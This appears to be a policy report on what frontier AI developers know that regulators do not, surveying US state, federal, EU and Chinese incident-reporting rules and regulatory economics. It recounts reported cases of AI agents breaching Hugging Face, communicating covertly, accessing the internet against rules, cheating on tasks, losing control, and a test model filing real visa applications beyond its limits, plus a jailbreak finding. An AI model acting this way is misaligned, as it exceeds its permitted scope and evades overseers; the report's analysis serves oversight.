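# What frontier AI developers know that governments do not, and whether mandatory reporting can close the gap

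## What a developer knows and its regulator does not

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They know a good deal about their models that governments do not, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require them to report some of it. How much these requirements can achieve depends on what information regulators lack and whether the companies have it.

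On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. (An agent is a model set up to take actions, such as running code, as well as to write text.) Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and five days after the disclosure OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the attack.

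OpenAI could then reconstruct the incident day by day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) draws on records of training runs, server logs, security test results and the agents' written reasoning, all held by the company. According to these records, one agent first sent another an unauthorised message on 12 May, about two months before the agents reached Hugging Face. The model chiefly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a state official in early July had no product to try and no customers to hear from.

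Officials have since gained access to information slowly. California's attorney general announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In November the state sued. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Department of Justice) alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of the full set of incidents and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned a separate independent one and notified the organisations affected (Smalley, *California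 sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

The state and OpenAI disagree about who told whom. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's published account, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and it then notified Hugging Face. Anyone without the logs and the correspondence cannot check which account is correct. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Managers at OpenAI can ask their employees what they have seen, but an official usually hears such a worry only after an employee has decided to voice it outside the company.

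### Facts, effort and four kinds of missing knowledge

Economists say there is an information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows something relevant that the other does not. They distinguish hidden information from hidden action. Hidden information is a fact about the model or the firm that the regulator lacks, for instance that an unreleased model can break into well-defended servers. Hidden action is effort or care that the regulator cannot observe, such as how hard staff looked for dangerous behaviour before a launch, or whether anyone reads the alerts that a monitoring system sends at night.

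Mandatory reporting works better for facts, such as test scores, than for a company's judgments about its own work. An inspector who later obtains the company's files can catch a false score. A claim to have tested thoroughly is harder to check, because careful and careless companies can both make it and may both believe it.

For frontier AI, the missing knowledge is of four kinds: capabilities, incidents, safety practices and counterfactual conduct.

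Capabilities are what a model can do, including things its developer never set out to teach it. The gap in knowledge about them is widest for internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that outsiders can learn about a released model whatever its developer discloses, because users report problems, researchers analyse it and rivals take an interest, but a model kept inside the company gets none of this outside scrutiny. Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development, and the public learned of a leap in the model's cyber capabilities when Anthropic chose to disclose it, before the model's release (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*,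 2026).

Incidents are events in which a model caused harm or did something dangerous. A regulator may not know about individual cases or, more awkwardly, the total. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which models behave in ways their developer did not intend, along with six reports from the preceding six months. California's figure of more than 80 losses of control followed two months later. Only OpenAI can explain how the two counts fit together, because they may cover different periods and use different definitions, and one report may deal with many events.

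Safety practices cover what a company does to keep its models from causing harm and how well it does so. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general method of getting round the model's safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own external testing campaigns confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version, so the government's specialists had to rely on OpenAI's account.

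Counterfactual conduct is what a firm would have done, or would do, under different rules or conditions. After the July breach OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. No log shows whether it would have paused if Hugging Face had never noticed the intrusion, or held off if a rival had released a stronger model that week. Some of OpenAI's managers may have a fair idea and others would be guessing, but all of them have reasons to prefer the more flattering answer.

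### When the developer does not know either

Developers know some things about AI risk that governments do not, but other things are unknown to both. Disclosure rules cannot reveal what nobody has measured. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for and monitor emerging risks. The same report finds a lack of evidence on how to measure the severity and prevalence of those risks, and developers lack that evidence too. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers score their models, often miss important capabilities, and *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that even a full set of scores is therefore hard to translate into a level of risk.

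A team within a company can know things that its leaders do not. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or the significance of the communication between agents. Staff closed a known security hole and rebuilt the affected system, and the tests resumed. OpenAI did not connect its agents' activity to Hugging Face until 20 July. If a regulator had asked those leaders on 6 July for a list of dangerous model behaviour, they could have answered honestly and still omitted the most important behaviour.

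Outsiders sometimes find problems that a developer has missed. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities, which Charnock and colleagues cite in favour of openness. A company may also prefer not to find out about its problems. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004), a study of how agencies get information out of industry, observes that a firm gains from ignorance when knowledge would bring pressure for costly changes. A duty to disclose does not remove that incentive, though a duty to test might help.

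### What a regulator needs the knowledge for

Coglianese and colleagues break the regulator's work into tasks. Officials have to learn the nature, size and probability of a harm and understand its causes. They also have to identify actions they could require or forbid, and estimate each action's consequences, including side effects and how many firms will comply.

To find the problem, a regulator most needs to know about capabilities, which warn of future harm, and incidents, which reveal harm that has happened or nearly did.

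Causes are harder to establish. When Firestone tyres began to blow out on American roads, the road-safety regulator had to separate the effects of heat, underinflation, tyre design and production, and the vehicles themselves. The causes of the July breach are also hard to separate. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the security test they were taking, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board during the breach came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced earlier cheating, and that the monitors used to read agents' reasoning elsewhere in the company were not running on these tests. Each finding suggests a different rule, and an official needs the training records, the test results and a candid account of safety practices to judge between them.

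Coglianese and colleagues argue that firms know more than agencies about present risks, and that their advantage is usually greater still on possible changes to the status quo, including remedies. For example, the operator of a plant that emits vinyl chloride, a toxic industrial chemical, knows far better than any agency how the plant might emit less. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If that is right, requiring such monitoring on all internal tests looks like an obvious rule to consider. But the estimate may be generous, and a regulator would want to rerun it, because OpenAI's investigators had already used hindsight to sharpen their monitors for this kind of behaviour, at least in their retrospective review.

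Estimating a rule's consequences requires estimating what developers would have done without it. A rule adds little besides paperwork if every frontier developer would have put monitors on its internal tests after July anyway. It is worth a great deal if some would have dropped them once attention faded or they saw the computing bill.

An agency can try to investigate without the firm's help, but the precedents are discouraging. When David Kessler ran the US Food and Drug Administration, he wanted to show that cigarette makers were adding nicotine. Laboratory staff repeated their tests hundreds of times and produced nothing useful. Kessler found much better evidence inside the industry.

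### Capability reports and incident reports

The new laws rely mainly on capability reports and incident reports. A capability report is a developer's account of what a model can do, how the developer tested it and what risks it found. An incident report is a notice to an authority that a model caused harm, or did something the law lists as dangerous.

*Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Mulani and Whittlestone, set out an early design for capability reports. Developers would list every evaluation they had run and its results, together with the computing power, the chips and their location, and would send fuller versions as a model moved from planning through training to release. Mulani and Whittlestone argue that officials would need the report even if they could try the finished model, because the government may lack the skill to run some of the tests,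 some facts cannot be learned by using the model, and a report can arrive before the model is complete. Charnock and colleagues extend the idea to models in internal use and ask for considerable detail about safety practices. Developers would disclose how long models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors.

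| What the regulator lacks | What a capability report could supply | What an incident report could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test results, computing power, comparison with released models | Proof that a model can do something, once it has done it |
| Incidents | Little, unless the developer includes failures during testing | The event itself, if the law covers it |
| Safety practices | A description of safeguards and of attempts to defeat them | Which safeguards failed or were missing on one occasion |
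| Counterfactual conduct | Stated plans, which the developer can revise | At most a hint, from how the firm reacted |

What a government learns depends heavily on the reporting trigger, the legal test for which events a developer must report. California's law did not cover the July breach, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Kwon and Casper note that even a well-drawn trigger captures failures but not the ordinary operations that preceded them, so officials have no baseline for noticing that something is going wrong. Periodic summaries help with the baseline, but officials cannot check them without the underlying data. The power to demand more is only a partial remedy because an agency has to know what to ask for, and Coglianese and colleagues find that firms that release exactly what an agency requested rarely add anything to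 it.

Four views of these duties compete. *The Closing Window* argues for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware, since a company could otherwise train a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. Sceptics expect companies to respond to reporting duties by looking for fewer dangers, and Mulani and Whittlestone warned against discouraging tests that might reveal them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for independent experts with access to confidential material, and governments could also look for themselves. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that developers will not volunteer near misses (events that caused no incident but could foreseeably have led to one) while candour damages their reputation. The disagreement is largely about facts: whether reporting triggers catch the events that matter, whether companies search less when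 findings can hurt them, whether outsiders can verify what they receive, whether legal protection makes companies more candid, and how well developers understand their own models.

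## What developers must report today

The federal government first required reports on frontier models in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets officials require information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 computing operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to describe their training activity and share results from red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it behaves) and how they protected those weights. The order did not require developers to report incidents. In September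 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter, but it never finalized the rule, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Three states have since passed reporting laws. California passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, and Illinois passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, after bargaining with lawmakers, an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaced the original article with a new one that takes much of its wording from California's law. The final version left out the independent audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

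California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The RAISE Act and most of SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three that already requires developers to report.

The three laws share a design, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims.

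### Who must report

All three state laws apply to "frontier developers", defined by the computing power used in training. The threshold is again 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run it intends to take past the threshold, so some of its duties can begin before it has a finished model.

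A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish safety frameworks and report on internal use. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to do so.

Few companies currently meet these tests. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed the threshold and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm also notes that a state's law can apply to developers based elsewhere. New York's Act covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, but exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities.

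### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The reporting trigger in all three states is a "critical safety incident", and the three definitions are the same in substance. An event qualifies if it fits any one of four descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
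- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion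 or theft if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion. The laws also exclude risks from information that is already public in much the same form and risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, observe that every category except deception requires actual harm. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft alone does not fall under the weights category. The deception category requires no injury, but all of its conditions must be met at once. None of the statutes defines "deceptive techniques" or "materially increased", so developers must interpret those terms themselves when deciding whether they have to report.

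### What goes into an incident report, and when

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they learn enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In New York, a developer that formally determines that an incident has occurred also has 72 hours from that determination. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, developers in all three states have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police rather than the office that receives ordinary reports.

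The report can be short. The reporting forms must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers do not have to supply logs, identify a cause or propose a remedy. They may file an amended report if they learn more later, but are not required to.

New York's regulator can ask for more in future, because the RAISE Act gives it general power to make rules, including on the information developers must supply after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has a narrower power, to designate federal standards that developers may follow instead of the state's. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but its mandate does not cover the definition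 of a critical safety incident.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through the same channels. Officials must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

### Capabilities and internal use

The state laws obtain information about capabilities mainly by requiring developers to publish it. A large developer must write and follow a "frontier AI framework", a public document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, its security for unreleased weights, and its plans for critical safety incidents. The developer chooses the thresholds. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

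A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Much of the report is basic product information, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report is the closest equivalent in the state laws to the capability report that Mulani and Whittlestone proposed, but it comes at release and contains summaries, while they wanted every evaluation and its result. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

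A developer does not have to produce a transparency report for a model that it uses only inside the company, because these laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The framework must still explain how the developer decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company and how it manages the resulting risks, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. A large developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, normally every three months. The statutes do not prescribe a method for these assessments or specify what a summary must contain.

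In California, a developer can choose a different schedule for the summaries if it is reasonable and the developer notifies the state in writing. In New York and Illinois, a developer can change the schedule only if the state's office or agency agrees.

SB 315 also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Illinois is the first state to require this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer can require that this happen on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers the section of the Act on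 frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor would examine it mainly through the framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

### Who sees the reports, and what happens to a developer that does not file

California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services. New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and large developers will share the cost. Illinois requires developers to send incident reports to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general.

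All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws, so a journalist or a rival company cannot obtain them by request. Officials can pass incident reports to other parts of government. New York's office can also pass on internal-use summaries, but the sharing provisions in California and Illinois do not mention them. The public will eventually receive annual reports with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

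The laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. California and Illinois also protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report the developer to the authorities, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that it is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. Large developers in both states must provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns.

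| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or from grounds for reasonable belief | 72 hours from grounds for reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
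| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| First annual report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
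| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In each state, the attorney general must sue to recover these penalties. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement with details of their owners and contacts, and the regulator can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it operates without one.

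### Federal practices without a federal duty

A developer could meet its state incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent to or stricter than its own. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also required independent audits. The three laws allow states to designate federal "guidance documents" as well as laws and regulations. A voluntary federal document could therefore become binding on a developer that chose to follow it, because failing to meet the designated standard would violate state law.

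No general federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reported in mid-September that developers had no broad obligation to disclose such behaviour if it had not yet caused concrete harm. Narrower rules can still apply. Public companies must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, and every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data.

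The White House took up incident reporting in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on a live website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the White House's response. Its new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. There was still no general reporting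 statute to back the demand.

The following day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. It uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for such systems. Its ten practices include technical controls, monitoring, preserving evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, and notifying affected parties, the government and the public.

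NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an event in which an agent's "significant uninstructed actions" breach its operator's limits on a task or weaken the measures that keep it under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. Misbehavior caused by a hacker's planted instructions may be a serious security problem, but it is not a control incident under this definition. The operator's limits can be implicit, which matters in a case like the visa applications, where Anthropic may never have thought to forbid using the live site.

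A control incident does not have to affect anyone outside the company. If an agent switched off a monitor during an internal test, finished its task and harmed nobody, that could well be a control incident under the federal definition. Under the state laws, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had used deception and the episode also demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

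The guidance also covers near misses, which Hoefer describes as events where the risk of a control incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. Developers can report both incidents and near misses to the three agencies. The guidance recommends that they keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and analyse the root causes. A company that followed these recommendations would have a far fuller record than the state forms require, but it has no federal obligation to compile that record or hand it over.

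More federal guidance is likely. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident information sharing and updated guidelines for cybersecurity incident response among the agency's areas for future work. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill in Congress that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Senators are also considering a proposal to let the commerce secretary seek evidence that developers are taking precautions against harm. A separate executive order on frontier models sets up a voluntary scheme that includes government access to models before release.

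### The European Union's duties and powers

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest reporting duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can designate others. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold, or once it knows that the model will.

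Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. They must also track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Where appropriate, they must also report to national authorities.

EU law defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition has no threshold like the 50 casualties or $1 billion in the American definition of catastrophic risk, and it covers some harms, such as unlawful discrimination,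 that the state laws do not mention. But like most of the American categories, it covers only incidents that have already caused harm.

Most of the detail on how to comply with the Act is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta declined. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they meet the Act's requirements, while companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

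The Code's main capability report is the Safety and Security Model Report. A signatory sends it to the AI Office by the time it places a model on the EU market. In some circumstances, it can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim version first. The report describes the model's capabilities and behaviour, how the developer identified and analysed systemic risks, what safeguards it applied and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It includes available reports from external evaluators. The AI Office receives the text without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Signatories must update the report when they have reason to believe their justification no longer holds, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models on the market.

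The Code turns the requirement to report incidents "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Developers must submit an initial report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of weights or a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. They have ten days to report a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

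These reports must contain much more than the American ones. A signatory must give the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the model involved, its own response and a root cause analysis, as far as it knows them at each stage. Under the Code, a developer includes data on near misses only as supporting evidence, if they seem connected with a serious incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

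The Act covers internal deployment less directly than the American laws do. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. But if a model does reach the market, the Commission treats its life cycle as starting with the main training run, and the Code expects signatories to assess risks throughout that cycle. A model that a company never offers in the EU and uses only for its own research could stay outside these duties.

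The AI Office can also demand information that a developer has not volunteered. Article 91 allows the Commission to require documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model through an API or to its source code. Under Article 93, it can order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses a request, or answers it with incorrect or misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

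The Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act requires officials to protect confidential information, but Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange it with regulators abroad under a confidentiality agreement. An American agency could in principle learn about an American model that way.

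### China

China's rules apply mainly to services offered to the public. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Providers that discover illegal content must stop and report it. Since November 2025, a general cybersecurity rule has also required network operators to report larger incidents within hours, or within one hour if they operate critical infrastructure. But this rule concerns damage to networks and data, and has no separate category for a model that escapes its developer's control.

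## Why claims about what a firm would otherwise do are hard to check

The duties in these laws mostly concern what a developer has done, measured or planned. A legislator deciding whether to pass or keep a rule also needs to know what developers would do without it. Economists first studied a simpler version of this problem, in which the firm hides only its costs.

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, considered a regulator who sets a monopolist's price and can subsidize it, but cannot see its production costs. If the regulator asked the firm for its costs and set a price to cover them, the firm would exaggerate. The regulator therefore commits in advance to a schedule that gives a price and a subsidy for every cost the firm might report. It chooses the schedule that does the most for welfare among those under which the firm never makes a loss and never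 gains by lying.

In the standard case, the best price for a firm with cost c is:

p(c) = c + (1 − α) × F(c) / f(c)

Here c is the firm's cost of making one more unit. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is how much the regulator values a dollar of the firm's profit relative to a dollar for consumers. F(c) is the probability that the firm's cost is c or less, and f(c) is the probability density at c, which is roughly how likely the cost is to be very close to c.

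A regulator who could see a firm's costs would set the price at c, and consumers would buy every unit worth more to them than it cost to make. The second term raises the price above c, so consumers buy less. A firm with costs below c could claim that its cost was c and keep the difference on every unit it sold, so the regulator has to let it earn at least that much for telling the truth. This gain, which the firm keeps because the regulator cannot see its true costs or intentions, is called an information rent. The higher price reduces the rent because a firm that claims a cost of c sells fewer units and so gains less by lying.

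Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, explain the fraction F(c)/f(c) in much the same way: each extra unit from a firm with cost c obliges the regulator to pay more to every firm with a lower cost. F(c) is the probability that the regulator faces one of those lower-cost firms, and f(c) measures how likely the firm is to have cost c and lose sales to the mark-up. If costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and the regulator gives profit no weight (α = 0), F(c)/f(c) equals c, so a firm with a cost of 0.3 has a mark-up of 0.3 and sells at 0.6. If α is 1, the mark-up disappears because the regulator no longer minds paying the rent.

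### A safeguard worth 7

The same trade-off arises when a regulator buys a single safeguard. Suppose the safeguard is worth 7 to the public and costs the firm either 2 or 6. The firm knows its cost, but the regulator knows only that the two costs are equally likely. The regulator wants the public to gain as much as possible after paying the firm.

| What the regulator does | Public's gain if the cost is 2 | Public's gain if the cost is 6 | Average gain |
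|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the cost and pays exactly that | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Offers 6 to any firm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Offers 2 to any firm | 5 | 0, because the firm refuses | 2.5 |

If the regulator offers 6, it always secures the safeguard, but a firm with a cost of 2 keeps 4 as information rent. This happens half the time, so the public's average gain falls from 3 to 1. If the regulator offers 2, it pays no rent, but a firm with a cost of 6 refuses, and the public goes without a safeguard worth 1 more than it would have cost. This also happens half the time, so the average gain falls only to 2.5. The regulator should therefore make the low offer, even though it will sometimes lose a safeguard worth having.

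*Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) gives a two-cost version of Baron and Myerson's rule, and it leads to the same choice. The regulator adds a charge to the expensive firm's cost of 6. The charge is the cost gap of 4, multiplied by the odds that the firm is cheap (here 1 to 1) and by 1 − α, where α is the value the regulator places on a dollar of company profit. If α is 0, the total is 10, which is more than the safeguard's value of 7. The total falls below 7 only if α is above 0.75, so a regulator who counted a dollar of profit as 80 cents would pay the 6.

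AI regulators usually require safeguards rather than pay for them. The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU impose duties and fines, and developers bear the cost of complying. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, removed subsidies and taxes from Baron and Myerson's model and found conditions under which a simple price cap is the best policy. If the regulator must keep every firm operating, the cap has to be high enough for a firm with the highest possible cost to break even. Firms with lower costs then benefit from the regulator's belief that costs might be high. A safety rule that every developer must be able to afford has the same weakness, because any developer can gain by persuading officials that the rule would ruin it.

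Baron and Myerson assume that the regulator knows the probability of each possible cost. An AI regulator would probably struggle to estimate those probabilities, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and little history of what their safeguards cost. Guo and Shmaya (2025) drop the assumption and look for a policy that works "fairly well" in all circumstances, which may be a more realistic goal for an AI regulator.

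### From hidden costs to hidden conduct

An auditor with enough access might be able to measure a cost a firm has incurred, but there is no comparable record of what the firm would otherwise have done.

It can also turn an apparently good bargain into a loss. Suppose the firm with a cost of 2 has customers who already insist on the safeguard, so the firm would install it without payment. The firm has no reason to mention this and accepts the 2. The regulator thinks its offer yields 2.5 on average, but it is actually paying 2 half the time for a safeguard that would have been installed anyway, for an average loss of 1. Raising the offer to 6 would lose even more, and the best policy would be to pay nobody.

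The missing quantity is additionality, the part of a firm's good conduct that would not have happened without a rule or payment. The best evidence on how much it can matter comes from American farming.

The US Department of Agriculture's Conservation Reserve Program pays landowners $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion a year to stop farming cropland for ten years and plant grass or trees or create wildlife habitat. Landowners bid for contracts in an auction. The department scores each bid on the payment requested, the environmental sensitivity of the land and the kind of planting offered, then accepts every bid above a cut-off score. Aspelund and Russo (2023), in *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets*, linked the bids in seven auctions between 2009 and 2021 to satellite images of how the bidders used their land.

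The value of a conservation contract can be written as B × (1 − a₀) − c, where B is the public benefit of conserving the land and c is the landowner's cost of taking the contract. a₀ is 1 if the landowner would have conserved the land anyway and 0 if not. Once a landowner has signed, nobody can observe a₀, and the government cannot write a contract that depends on it.

Aspelund and Russo addressed this problem with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. A landowner who narrowly won a contract is much like one who narrowly lost, so the losers show what the winners would have done without one. The comparison is fair only if bidders cannot deliberately place their bids just above the cut-off. The cut-off depends on rival bids and on how many acres the government will accept, and bidders know neither in advance. They found no cluster of bids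 just above the cut-off and no difference in how much land the two groups had farmed before the auction.

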